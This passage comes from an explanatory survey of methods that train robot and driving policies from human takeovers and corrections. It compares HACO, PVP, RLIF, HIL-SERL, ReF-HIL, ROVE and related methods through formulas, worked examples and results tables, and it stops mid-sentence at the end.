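Imitation has three quarters of the weight when λ = 3 and none when λ = 0, which leaves only the Q-function. The weight on imitation grows when the policy strays further from the person's average action than the variation in the person's actions would justify, and shrinks otherwise. The loss also works for continuous actions, whereas ICoPro has to compare actions from a fixed list.

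On the knot task, SiLRI succeeded every time after an hour of training, while HG-DAgger's success rate fell to 40 per cent as clumsy takeovers accumulated in its data. When Zhao and colleagues replaced λ with a constant 0.5 on another task, the robot learned just as quickly at first but got worse after more poor takeovers. This suggests that a fixed balance can be a weakness, though the comparison did not include ICoPro.

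Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues change the reward instead. They consider it restrictive to assume that a teacher can supply corrective actions, and ask only which of two attempts at a task is better. Their method learns a correction from these preferences:

repaired reward = proxy reward + learned correction

It mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that the teacher rejected. In the traffic example, the learner would stop earning points for blocking the on-ramp. ICoPro leaves the reward wrong, so the labels have to keep counteracting it. However, a program generated the preferences in their experiments, and a preference between two long attempts doesn't show which action the learner should change.

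Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, store advice so that a small amount can be reused. When the learner reaches a similar situation, their method looks up the stored actions and may carry out the most common one, or their average if the actions are continuous. It does this less often as training goes on, so the learner comes to rely on what it has learned from the reward. This sped up early learning in simulation, especially on complex tasks. But the advisers were programs that gave the right advice at least 90 per cent of the time, and they gave advice far more often than ICoPro's teachers. The network used to find similar situations must also be trained beforehand on a teacher's behaviour, which would mean more work for a human teacher.

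## Learning values from takeovers without a task reward

HACO, PVP, RLIF and Predictive Preference Learning use takeovers as the training signal, so they don't need a task reward, whereas ICoPro does, though a rough one is enough. HACO, PVP and RLIF train a value function, while Predictive Preference Learning trains the policy directly.

Without a reward, the training target in deep Q-learning shrinks to

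target = γ × highest Q-value in the next state

The rule alone teaches the learner nothing, because a network that outputs zero for every action satisfies it. But if takeovers set the values of some actions, the rule passes those values back to the steps that led to those actions. HG-DAgger and IWR learn from each step separately, so they can't do this.

Suppose the car in the running example drifts right for four steps. At step 5 the learner is about to steer 0.4 to the right again, but the person takes over and steers −0.2. The person steers for three steps and then hands back control. Acceleration is 0.5 throughout, and γ is 0.9. During the takeover, the system records what the learner would have done.

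### HACO: a value for the person's action and a cost for needing it

HACO (Human-AI Copilot Optimization) comes from Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*. Its loss is

loss = (target − *Q*(*s*, executed action))² + *Q*(*s*, learner's action) − *Q*(*s*, person's action)

The last two terms apply only during a takeover. At step 5, they lower the value of steering 0.4 and raise the value of steering −0.2. The resulting proxy value reflects the person's preferences instead of points earned. HACO's target also includes a bonus for randomness, so the learner keeps exploring wherever the person lets it.

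This creates a loophole. High values build up in the states where the person steers, so the learner can gain by provoking takeovers. HACO therefore charges a cost at the first step of each one:

cost = 1 − cosine of the angle between the learner's action and the person's action

To compute the cost, the method treats each action as an arrow, with steering on one axis and acceleration on the other. The cost is 0 if the two arrows point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. At step 5 the cost is about 0.51, but it would have been 1.96 if the person had also braked at −0.5. A second value function estimates future costs, and the policy maximises the proxy value minus this estimate, plus the same bonus for randomness.

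The cost depends on the angle because people react late. By the time they take over, the learner may already be steering back, and a fixed cost would penalize that correction. When Li and colleagues tried a fixed cost of 1, the car learned to stay at its starting point. With no cost, it drove straight for the edge of the road. Neither version reached its destination, though each had only one training run.

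The HACO experiments put real people at a steering wheel in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and used 50 scenes for training and 50 others for testing. After about 50 minutes of training, or 30,000 steps, the learner reached its destination in 83 per cent of the test drives. The person had steered for 8,316 of those steps. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm that used the task's reward reached 82 per cent, but took a million steps and had about 2,760 crashes in training, compared with 30 for HACO. HACO's learner drove too cautiously, because people tend to slow down when they rescue a car.

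### PVP: plus one and minus one

HACO's last two terms can keep pushing the two values apart without limit. PVP (Proxy Value Propagation), from Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, gives each a fixed target instead:

takeover loss = (*Q*(*s*, person's action) − 1)² + (*Q*(*s*, learner's action) + 1)²

Expanding this loss gives twice HACO's two terms plus the squares of both values, and the squares stop the values from growing. A second loss pulls the value of every executed action, including those the learner took when driving alone, towards the reward-free target. This is temporal-difference learning, which updates each estimate from the estimate for the next step.

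Giving the person's actions a reward of +1 and the replaced actions a reward of −1 would reward the learner for driving badly enough to keep the person at the wheel. Nobody carried out the replaced actions, so there is no next state from which to compute their targets. Only the +1 is left, and the three takeover steps in the example would be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Peng and colleagues tried this, and the policy learned nothing however much the person intervened.

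All the tests of PVP used real people, five students with driving licences. In MetaDrive with a keyboard, the learner succeeded in 86 per cent of test drives after 40,000 steps, of which people had steered 14,600. Without the second loss, which spreads the values, it succeeded in only 22 per cent. Adding the task's own reward did not help. In another simulator, CARLA, the standard version succeeded in 73 per cent of drives, but a version that chose its actions partly at random succeeded in 20 per cent. People said the random version swerved so often that they found it hard to respond in time. All these success rates are somewhat inflated, because each comes from the best policy saved during a run.

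### RLIF: only the timing counts

HACO and PVP both assume that the person's action is good. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Copying the driver teaches the car to brake hard, when it should learn to avoid the situation. RLIF (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback) therefore uses the takeover as a reward:

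reward = −1 for the last step before a takeover, and 0 for every other step

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then learns to avoid takeovers. It also trains on the person's actions, but nothing marks them as correct.

The table shows what the three methods would learn from the example if the policy hadn't changed yet and all other values were zero. It leaves out the slight effect of PVP's second loss on the values at step 5.

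| Action | HACO: expected takeover cost | PVP: value | RLIF: value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, learner | 0.33 | 0.66 | −0.73 |
| Step 2, learner | 0.37 | 0.73 | −0.81 |
| Step 3, learner | 0.41 | 0.81 | −0.90 |
| Step 4, learner | 0.46 | 0.90 | −1 |
| Step 5, learner (replaced) | 0.51 | −1 | Not labelled |
| Step 5, person | – | +1 | 0 |

PVP gives step 4 a high value because a good action followed, even though the person took that action, whereas RLIF gives step 4 the full penalty. HACO's proxy value also spreads back to earlier steps, but the takeover cost counts against it. In PVP, the −1 at step 5 should carry over to similar actions in similar states, which may be why the high values before a takeover did little harm in the driving tests.

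RLIF needs the timing of takeovers to be informative. Luo and colleagues assume that the person takes over with a high probability, such as 0.95, whenever

value of person's action > value of learner's action + δ

and with a low probability otherwise. The values here are the person's own judgement, which may be much better than their driving. Under this assumption, they prove that

RLIF's shortfall ≤ smaller of (shortfall of judgement, shortfall of driving) + δε ÷ (1 − γ)

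A shortfall is how far a policy scores below the best possible one, and ε is how often the learner's choices differ from the person's. DAgger's bound contains only the shortfall of the person's driving. Suppose the best policy scores 100, the person drives at 60 but judges like a driver who scores 95, and the last term is 2. RLIF's policy is within 7 points of the best (5 + 2), while DAgger's bound allows a gap of 42 (40 + 2).

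The simulated tests used programs as teachers. The table shows the results for a two-legged walking robot. A very good policy scores 100.

| Teacher's own score | RLIF | RLIF, takeovers at random | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| About 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 |
| About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |

The weakest teacher walked badly but was very good at judging when to take over, because it used a value function learned from a policy that scored about 110. When the value function came from a policy that scored about 10, RLIF's score fell from 103 to 34. RLIF can therefore learn well from a teacher that performs the task poorly only if that teacher can recognise mistakes.

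A person also used RLIF to train a real robot arm, starting from five imperfect demonstrations. After 20 minutes, the arm inserted a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in all 20 trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding 95 per cent of the time.

### Predictive Preference Learning: correcting states the learner never reached

The three value-based methods pass information from a takeover back to earlier steps. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) presents a method, Predictive Preference Learning (PPL), that passes it forward to later steps. Once a second, the system predicts where the car will be over the next ten steps if the learner keeps repeating its current action, and shows this path to the person as a row of dots. If the path ends in a crash, the person can take over before the car gets there.

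PPL then copies the correction to the first *L* predicted states. With *L* = 4, the takeover at step 5 teaches the learner to prefer −0.2 to 0.4 at step 5 and in the four positions the car would have reached by continuing to steer 0.4. The car never entered those positions, because the person turned it away, so HG-DAgger would have no labels for them. The loss is

loss = −log σ(β log π(preferred action) − β log π(rejected action)) − log π(person's action)

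Here π is the probability the policy gives to an action, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The first part uses the copied preferences, and the second is behaviour cloning on the states where the person actually steered.

A copied label may be wrong. For example, by the fourth predicted position the car might be almost off the road, where the person would steer −0.6 instead of the copied −0.2. Cai and colleagues prove that the learner's shortfall depends on two errors. Increasing *L* reduces one by covering more of the states the learner is likely to visit, but increases the other by making the copied actions less accurate. In tests with a trained program as the teacher, *L* = 4 worked best in MetaDrive.

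Those tests also show that the rejected action matters. PPL succeeded in 81 per cent of drives, but in 36 per cent when it only imitated the person's action in the predicted states. Behaviour cloning on the person's real steps did slightly better, at 42 per cent. The predictions don't have to be perfect, since predicting with a simple formula for the car's motion gave 78 per cent.

PPL reached a success rate of 76 per cent with a real person in only 10,000 steps, or 12 minutes. The person steered for 2,900 steps, compared with 4,900 for PVP. The next table compares this result with the success rates, in per cent, from the HACO and PVP studies, which also used real people in MetaDrive.

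| Method | HACO study: steering wheel, 30,000–50,000 steps | PVP study: keyboard, 40,000–51,000 steps | PPL study: gamepad, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 4 | 5 | – |
| IWR | 64 | 47 | 23 |
| HACO | 83 | 14 | 11 |
| PVP | – | 86 | 46 |
| PPL | – | – | 76 |

HACO's success rate fell from 83 to 14 per cent between the first two studies, although Peng and Zhou worked on both and the second gave it more steps. Peng and colleagues point to HACO's random actions and to its sampling, which draws far more of the learner's steps than the person's. But HACO had both in the first study too, so the keyboard or the people probably account for some of the drop. PPL clearly learns faster than PVP, but PVP reached 86 per cent after 40,000 steps, so it is unclear which would end up better.

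### Silence is not approval

PVP treats the steps where nobody intervened as steps the person was happy with, and RLIF gives them a reward of zero, the highest it can give. Yet the person may have been distracted, or may have been waiting to see whether the learner would recover. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that PVP needs attentive people who demonstrate good actions. They give a bound on the number of unwanted actions during training, with later ones discounted:

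unwanted actions ≤ (κ + εψ) ÷ (1 − γ)

Here κ is the chance that the person lets a bad action pass, ε is the chance that the person's own action is bad, and ψ is the share of steps the person controls. With κ = 0.02, ε = 0.05, ψ = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 3.5. Most of it comes from missed errors, even though the person is less likely to miss an error than to make one. The bound applies only during training and doesn't cover how missed errors affect the finished policy.

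*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, November 2026) examined how people actually intervene. Eight people familiar with controlling robots supervised a simulated arm on three tasks, producing about 200,000 steps. The researchers judged each action with value functions from policies they had trained separately.

The learner's current action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times, which contradicts RLIF's assumption. People instead took over after a lack of progress over the preceding steps. Their corrections were also often poor. In 30 per cent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the learner's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections. In the rest, PVP would assign +1 to the worse action and −1 to the better one. People also sometimes had a different solution in mind, such as grasping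 an object from the left when the learner was getting better at grasping it from the right.

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the finding about progress into a simulated teacher. It takes over with one probability if

value now − value *k* steps ago < δ

and with another probability otherwise. On new data from people, this rule flagged 61 per cent of the takeover steps, while a rule based on the quality of the current action flagged 45 per cent. But only 18 per cent of the steps it flagged were real takeovers, compared with 11 per cent for the other rule, so most of what decides the timing is still unexplained.

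The choice of rule affects which learning method appears to be best. Six methods ranked in the same order under the progress rule as in tests with four real people, but not under the other rule. This check is limited, since it covered only six methods, two of them versions of the researchers' own, but it is a reason for caution about RLIF's simulated results, which came from a teacher that judged single actions. With the four real people, RLIF failed to learn either of two simulated tasks in the time allowed.

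### Q-OIL: takeovers as suggestions to explore

If corrections are unreliable, the learner can treat them as places worth exploring. Q-OIL (Q-Optimistic Intervention Learning) gives each takeover step a small bonus *b*. Unlike the four methods above, it also needs a task reward, though this can be as simple as 1 for success and 0 otherwise. It trains two value functions:

task target = reward + γ × task value of the next state

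optimistic target = reward + *b* (during takeovers) + γ × task value of the next state

The policy maximises the optimistic value, with a small extra term for imitating the corrections. Because both targets use the *task* value of the next state, the bonus can't spread to earlier steps. With *b* = 0.1, the person's actions at steps 5, 6 and 7 each gain 0.1, and step 4 gains nothing. With a single value function, the three bonuses would add up to 0.27 at step 5 and pass 0.24 back to step 4, rewarding the drift that caused the takeover. HACO closes this loophole with a cost. In simulation, the single-function version got worse as the bonus grew, while Q-OIL worked about equally well for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. The bonus also has less effect as takeovers become rarer.

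Q-OIL did best in the tests with four real people and when one person supervised a real robot arm on three tasks. On two harder tasks with two arms, a person helped to improve a large pretrained policy. With Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50 per cent of attempts and poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70 per cent. Without the bonus, the success rates were 0 and 30 per cent, with more human control. The pouring figures come from only ten attempts each. Most methods, including HG-DAgger, did well when the simulated teachers were perfect, so Q-OIL's advantage depends on people being imperfect.

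### Correcting a robot before it makes a mistake

Another reply, also from November 2026, changes what the operator sees. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a headset that draws the robot's planned movement in the real workspace, 1.5 seconds ahead. The operator takes over if the plan looks wrong. Their method, PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop), keeps displaying new plans during the takeover, and the operator hands back control when a plan looks acceptable.

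PHIL counts that last plan as approved and the earlier ones as rejected. Approval therefore means that the operator has looked at a plan and let it go ahead. PHIL pairs each rejected plan with the 30 actions the robot actually carried out from the same moment. PPL also learns from such preferences, but it has to guess what the person would do in imagined states. For each pair, PHIL computes

loss = −log σ(β × (imitation loss of rejected plan − imitation loss of executed actions))

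The method uses the policy's existing imitation loss, so it also works for diffusion policies. Training continues on the original demonstrations at the same time.

All the tests used human operators and real robots. With five correction episodes per condition, PHIL raised the average success rate of a diffusion policy to 70.3 per cent, compared with 44.0 per cent for HG-DAgger. For a large pretrained policy, the rates were 76.9 per cent with PHIL and 57.8 per cent with HG-DAgger. HG-DAgger's operators had no preview, so Jiang and colleagues also tested the preview and the loss separately. The table shows success rates in per cent for the diffusion policy with the fewest demonstrations, each measured over 25 attempts.

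| Task | Imitation, no preview | Imitation, preview | Preferences, no preview | Preferences, preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a banana | 56 | 56 | 48 | 56 |
| Fold a towel | 48 | 40 | 36 | 68 |
| Cook a carrot | 24 | 28 | 24 | 52 |
| Put a lemon in a drawer | 20 | 36 | 16 | 40 |

Neither change helped much by itself, except that the preview improved imitation on the lemon task. Early corrections also reduced unnecessary recovery movements, such as backing away when nothing had gone wrong. Policies that HG-DAgger trained on ordinary corrections made 214 of these movements in 120 successful attempts, while those it trained on early corrections made 21.

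However, imitation did better still on a mixture of two episodes with the preview and three without it, averaging 52 per cent over the four tasks, almost as high as PHIL's 54. The same mixture reduced PHIL's average to 12 per cent. An operator who sometimes notices an error too late would produce such a mixture, so PHIL may depend on people catching nearly every mistake in advance.

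## Takeovers in reinforcement learning on real robots

HACO, PVP and RLIF avoid the task reward because it can be hard to write. On many robot tasks, though, an image is enough to show whether the robot has succeeded. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning), which relies on this. A small network detects success from images and supplies the reward, and human takeovers help the robot succeed.

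### How HIL-SERL works

One of the tasks is to push a memory card into its slot on a computer motherboard. Training goes as follows:

1. A person moves the arm by remote control and marks camera images as success or failure. About 200 successes and 1,000 failures take five minutes to collect. A network learns from them to output 1 when the card is in the slot and 0 otherwise.
2. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
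3. The robot practises, choosing ten actions a second. The person watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or heads for trouble.
4. The robot's own steps go into a second buffer. Takeover steps go into both buffers.
5. Meanwhile, a separate process trains the networks on batches drawn half from each buffer, and regularly sends the robot an updated policy.

As in IWR, the equal draw keeps the human data influential even when the robot's own steps far outnumber it.

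The learning algorithm is off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions the current policy wouldn't choose. Its critic, the network that estimates Q-values, trains as in deep Q-learning, except that the target uses the value of the action the policy chooses in the next state instead of the highest value there. The policy then shifts towards actions with higher Q-values, with a bonus for randomness. The policy isn't trained to copy the person, so takeovers affect it only through the critic and the states they lead to.

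Luo and colleagues found that the robot improved faster when the person made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. They warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches to finish the task, because this makes the critic overestimate values and can destabilize training.

### Training times and results

HIL-SERL learned twelve tasks and subtasks, and each final policy succeeded in all 100 test attempts. A perfect score over 100 attempts is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 per cent. The table compares some of these policies with policies trained by imitation.

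| Task | Training time (hours) | Imitation: success | Imitation: seconds per attempt | HIL-SERL: seconds per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Clip a cable in place | 1.25 | 95% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Fit a car dashboard part (two arms) | 2 | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Fit a timing belt (two arms) | 6 | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

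Imitation learning succeeded 49.7 per cent of the time on average across the twelve tasks. For ten of them, the imitation method was HG-DAgger, with the same number of attempts as reinforcement learning and a similar number of takeovers per attempt. Takeovers were impractical for the other two, flipping an object and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, so the baseline was behaviour cloning on 200 and 50 demonstrations respectively. The researchers also tried Diffusion Policy on three tasks, but trained it only on demonstrations. A more expressive imitation learner with the same takeovers might have narrowed the gap with reinforcement learning.

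Takeovers mattered a great deal on some tasks. With 200 demonstrations and no takeovers, the same reinforcement learning method inserted the memory card 48 per cent of the time and never fitted the dashboard part, but flipped the object every time. Without demonstrations or takeovers, it never succeeded at any of the three tasks.

The share of steps under human control fell to zero during training. Takeovers were long at first and became brief. The share did not fall consistently with HG-DAgger. These results come from fixed workspaces where starting positions varied by a few centimetres at most on many tasks, and Luo and colleagues did not test the policies in less orderly surroundings.

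### Why the learner can surpass its corrections

Imitation learning methods such as HG-DAgger train the policy to copy the operator's actions as if they were correct. If an operator hesitates for two seconds above the slot, the policy learns to hesitate too. HIL-SERL instead trains a critic to estimate the value of those actions from the rewards that follow.

The discount factor penalises such delays. For the memory card, γ was 0.97 per action. A success after 8.3 seconds, or 83 actions, is worth 0.97⁸³ ≈ 0.08 at the start of the attempt. A success after 4.8 seconds is worth 0.97⁴⁸ ≈ 0.23, nearly three times as much. Training therefore favours quicker movements, even ones quicker than any the person showed the robot.

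It also learns from attempts that nobody corrected. Luo and colleagues plotted the positions the arm visited while learning to insert the card. Over time, these positions formed a funnel that narrowed towards the slot, and inside the funnel the critic distinguished sharply between good and bad actions. With HG-DAgger, the positions stayed more spread out. This fits the theory behind RLIF, in which reinforcement learning has more to gain when the person's corrections are worse.

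### Why a critic can undervalue a good correction

The same critic can make poor use of a good correction. In the running example, suppose the only reward is 1 for finishing the lap. The person steers −0.2 on the bend, keeps control and finishes. The target for −0.2 is based on what the *current policy* would achieve from the next state, not directly on the person's result. If the policy would probably leave the road at the next bend, and its value in that state is therefore only 0.1, the target for −0.2 is also about 0.1.

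That estimate is reasonable for the current policy, but it doesn't reflect that steering −0.2 can lead to success. The reward also has to propagate back through the estimates from the end of the lap, so the early steps of a long task can stay undervalued for some time.

### ReF-HIL: a minimum value for human actions

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than HIL-SERL, addresses this with a second set of value estimates. These come from implicit Q-learning, which learns from recorded actions without estimating the value of actions nobody tried. Training uses successful demonstrations, takeovers that ended in success, and failed attempts in which the person marked a state as unrecoverable. It also produces a reference policy that imitates the successful human data.

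The main critic then splits each value into two parts:

value of an action = value of the reference action + advantage over the reference action

The first part has a soft minimum:

loss = max(0, reference estimate − critic's value for the reference action)²

Suppose the reference action on the bend is −0.2, its estimated value is 0.6, and the critic values it at 0.2. The loss is 0.4² = 0.16, and training raises the critic's value. If the critic values the action at 0.8, the loss is zero, so the critic can still learn that the task can go better than it did for the person. Another loss pushes the values of up to ten actions before each takeover below the value of the reference action.

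The method also builds a "fence" around actions similar to the person's. Inside the fence, the policy follows the critic and pays nothing for differing from the person. Outside it, the value becomes

value of the reference action − *c* − (distance from the reference action)²

where *c* is a small constant. With *c* = 0.01, steering 0.4 is worth 0.6 − 0.01 − 0.36 = 0.23. A value like this can't exceed the reference action's, however much the critic would otherwise have overestimated an untested action.

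The tests used a real robot arm, 20 demonstrations per task and human corrections. The table shows how often, in per cent, the robot succeeded without human help. SiLRI adjusts the weight on imitation in each state.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 86.7 | 16.7 | 55.0 | 100 |
| Unscrew a cap | 76.7 | 1.7 | 36.7 | 100 |
| Fit a gear | 38.3 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 95.0 |
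| Insert a plug | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 91.7 |
| Route two cables | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 95.0 |

Each figure comes from 60 attempts with the final policy, so the table doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

The minimum value seems to matter more than the fence. Without the minimum value, success on cable routing fell from 95.0 to 46.7 per cent. Removing the fence lowered cable-routing success by 18.3 percentage points but raised success on the gear task to 100 per cent. With an imitation penalty added inside the fence, success on cable routing was 45 per cent after about 70 minutes, compared with 90 per cent for the normal version.

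Luo, Wang and colleagues also checked the critic's estimates along one successful 57-step attempt at cable routing. After about five minutes of training, the estimates differed from the actual discounted return by 0.136 on average. Without the minimum value, the difference was 0.648, and the critic greatly undervalued the early steps.

### OHP-RL: takeovers as preferences

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, leave the critic much as it is in HIL-SERL and send the human signal straight to the policy. At each takeover step, their method stores the person's action and the action the policy had proposed. It then adds this loss to the usual reinforcement learning loss:

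loss = gate × (distance from the person's action − distance from the rejected action)

In the example, the person preferred −0.2 to 0.4. If the policy still steers 0.4, the part in brackets is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. At 0.1 it is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and at −0.2 it is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. At −0.3 it is 0.1 − 0.7, which is also −0.6. With a single steering value, the loss moves the policy as far as the person's action but doesn't pull it back if the critic assigns a higher value to steering further.

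The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that a separate network predicts for each state. In takeover states, it trains towards

gate target = σ(*Q* of the person's action − *Q* of the policy's current action)

where σ is the same squashing function as in PPL. If the person's action is worth 0.7 and the policy's 0.2, the target is σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62. If the policy later finds an action worth 0.5 more than the person's, the target drops to 0.38. In states from the robot's own practice, the gate trains towards zero, so that the preferences don't spread to situations where nobody expressed one.

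When the only reward is 1 for success, the two values differ by at most about 1, so the target stays between roughly 0.27 and 0.73 and can't switch the gate off completely. A critic that undervalues the person's action also weakens the preference, but the same bound limits this effect.

The three tests used a real arm and rewarded only success.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
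| Press a bell from above | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Move a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |

OHP-RL clearly led only on the ball task. On the sandbag task, it outperformed SiLRI when corrections were crude. When Mo and colleagues had the operator move the arm away from danger without helping it towards the goal, SiLRI's success rate fell to 30 per cent and OHP-RL's to 52 per cent.

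On the bell task, fixing the gate at 0.5 everywhere reduced success to 76 per cent, and learning from preferences without the task reward reduced it to 34 per cent. Training the gate towards 0.5 in takeover states and zero elsewhere kept success at 100 per cent, but the robot took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. Most of the gain in reliability therefore came from limiting the preferences to takeover states, while comparing the two actions mainly made the robot faster.

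### Corrections for large robot models: π\*0.6

The systems above train a small network for each task. A vision-language-action model is a much larger pretrained network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence improves such a model with RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies).

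The model first trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks. For a new task, it trains on demonstrations of that task and then makes a batch of attempts. Experts watch some of these and take over when necessary, and people judge whether each attempt succeeded. A second network then learns to predict how many steps remain before success, with a large penalty for failure. RECAP uses these predictions to estimate whether each action did better than expected.

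The policy trains on both good and bad actions, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" included in its input. When the robot is working, the system always supplies "Advantage: positive" to elicit better actions. This is ordinary supervised learning with an extra input, so it avoids the difficulty of applying standard policy-gradient methods to models that generate movements by a process similar to diffusion.

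Every human correction is labelled "positive", whatever the value network estimates. Amin and colleagues note that this assumes experts always correct well. They also say that takeovers disrupt the robot, vary in quality and can't improve subtle aspects of behavior such as speed. They use corrections to fix large mistakes and the robot's own practice to refine the rest.

After practicing with the full method, the robots completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as the same model had before practice when making espresso and folding varied laundry, and they failed about half as often. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. Two rounds of practice also doubled the number of boxes the robots assembled per hour, although the number dropped after the first round.

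These figures don't isolate what the corrections contributed. Two laundry experiments used no corrections. In one, practice raised the number of T-shirts and shorts folded per hour by 50 per cent. In the other, it removed a specific folding mistake, and the policy succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Corrections may matter more when the robot can't yet succeed by itself, as in the HIL-SERL tests.

### ROVE: when the takeover itself is clumsy

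*ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, questions the assumption that corrections are good. An operator uses motion capture and a headset to control a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. Takeovers are rougher than with a simple arm, and even skilled operators may hesitate, pull a hand back or repeat the robot's mistake before making progress.

ROVE divides each corrected attempt into the robot's own actions, the operator's adaptation and the recovery. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and the end of the adaptation stage carries a penalty of 500, the same as a failed attempt. The value network is therefore trained to rate everything before that point as leading to failure.

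The value network also gives more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones. Suppose a hand has slipped off an eraser, and from that state half the recorded attempts go on to a total of −100 and half to −300. An ordinary average is −200. ROVE weights errors in the two directions 0.7 and 0.3, which gives

0.7 × (−100) + 0.3 × (−300) = −160

It then computes an advantage for each stretch of 16 steps, with a penalty of 1 per step. If the operator hesitates and the value stays at −160, the advantage is −16. If the operator regains the eraser and the value rises to −130, the advantage is −16 + 30 = +14. Only the 30 per cent of stretches with the highest advantages get a positive label, whereas RECAP automatically gives one to every human action. The policy then learns from the labels much as in RECAP.

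The value network needs only images and instructions, so it can also learn from videos of people doing the task with their own hands. The researchers recorded 180 of these videos for each task, half of them showing failed attempts.

Over three rounds of practice and correction, ROVE raised the success rate from 45 to 80 per cent on wiping a whiteboard (20 attempts) and from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent on putting bread in a toaster (30 attempts). Its average success rate was also higher than that of the researchers' version of RECAP. HG-DAgger did worse than the original policy on both tasks and often hesitated, as its teachers had.

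### The human time behind the success rates

None of the success rates directly measures human effort. The next table sets them beside what the studies report about practice and human control.

| System | Final success rate | Practice | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 1 to 6 hours per task | Plotted share of steps, falling to zero |
| ReF-HIL | 92 to 100% | 18 to 63 minutes to reach 90% | Plotted share of steps |
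| ROVE, whiteboard | 80% | 232 attempts | 25.5% of the time |
| ROVE, toaster | 87% | 270 attempts | 4.5% of the time |
| π\*0.6, folding and labelling boxes | About 90% | 1,920 attempts | Takeovers in 720 attempts |

For HIL-SERL, training time is the best available guide to human effort, because a person supervised the robot while it practised. Training the twelve policies took 23.75 hours, or about two hours each. Training ran for 438,000 steps, which is about 12 hours of robot action at ten steps a second. The remaining time included resets, pauses and computation. On five of the tasks, a person also had to reset the scene between attempts, and on the Jenga task a person judged every result. A falling share of takeovers makes supervision easier, but doesn't shorten it as long as someone still has to watch.

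ReF-HIL's times leave out pretraining and the recording of demonstrations. Mo and colleagues plot the share of human control in OHP-RL but don't give a total in minutes. ROVE's percentages are more informative, but they leave out the pause before each takeover, which the researchers cut from the recordings. ROVE also uses a supervisor to watch for failure and an operator who has to get into position. Each task required at least 220 demonstrations beforehand.

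Experts spent roughly 120 hours on π\*0.6's 720 corrected box-assembly attempts, if each attempt lasted the ten minutes allowed in the final test. That is far more effort than HIL-SERL's policies took, though the task is longer and the model has to fold, label and stack a box. PHIL improved a large pretrained policy with far fewer corrections, but on simpler tasks.

HIL-SERL's results also vary greatly between laboratories. It succeeded every time in its own study, between 16 and 98 per cent of the time in the OHP-RL tests, and at most 16.7 per cent of the time in the ReF-HIL tests. The tasks, robots and operators differed, and the other groups were testing it against their own methods. It did better in *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), averaging 84 per cent success over five tasks, but with a human intervention rate of 54 per cent. A new user therefore cannot count on the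 takeover rate falling to zero.

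## How many labels interaction saves: theory and controlled comparisons

In the classic theory, behaviour cloning's shortfall relative to the expert can grow with the square of the task's length, while DAgger's grows only in proportion to the length if mistakes are easy to recover from. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that much of this difference comes from the way earlier work analysed behaviour cloning. They also proved that no interactive method can improve on behaviour cloning in general if a labelled run counts the same as a demonstration.

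### Why demonstrations can be enough

Suppose the learner sees 990 demonstrations and has to choose among 1,000 deterministic policies, one of which is the teacher's. A policy that departs from the teacher's actions in 1 per cent of complete runs would match all the demonstrations with probability 0.99⁹⁹⁰, or about 0.00005. With 1,000 candidates, the chance that at least one policy this bad matches every demonstration is below 5 per cent. So a learner that picks a policy consistent with all the demonstrations will very probably depart from the teacher in fewer than 1 per cent of runs.

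This calculation doesn't depend on the length of a run, because a longer run gives a bad policy more chances to go wrong but also gives each demonstration more chances to expose it. It also doesn't matter whether the learner or the teacher chooses the actions, because both meet the same states until they first disagree. If a run can earn at most 100 points, the learner loses at most 100 × 0.01 = 1 point on average. The older analysis started from an average error rate per step, and then had to allow for the possibility that each error ruins the rest of the run.

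Foster and colleagues' general bound is

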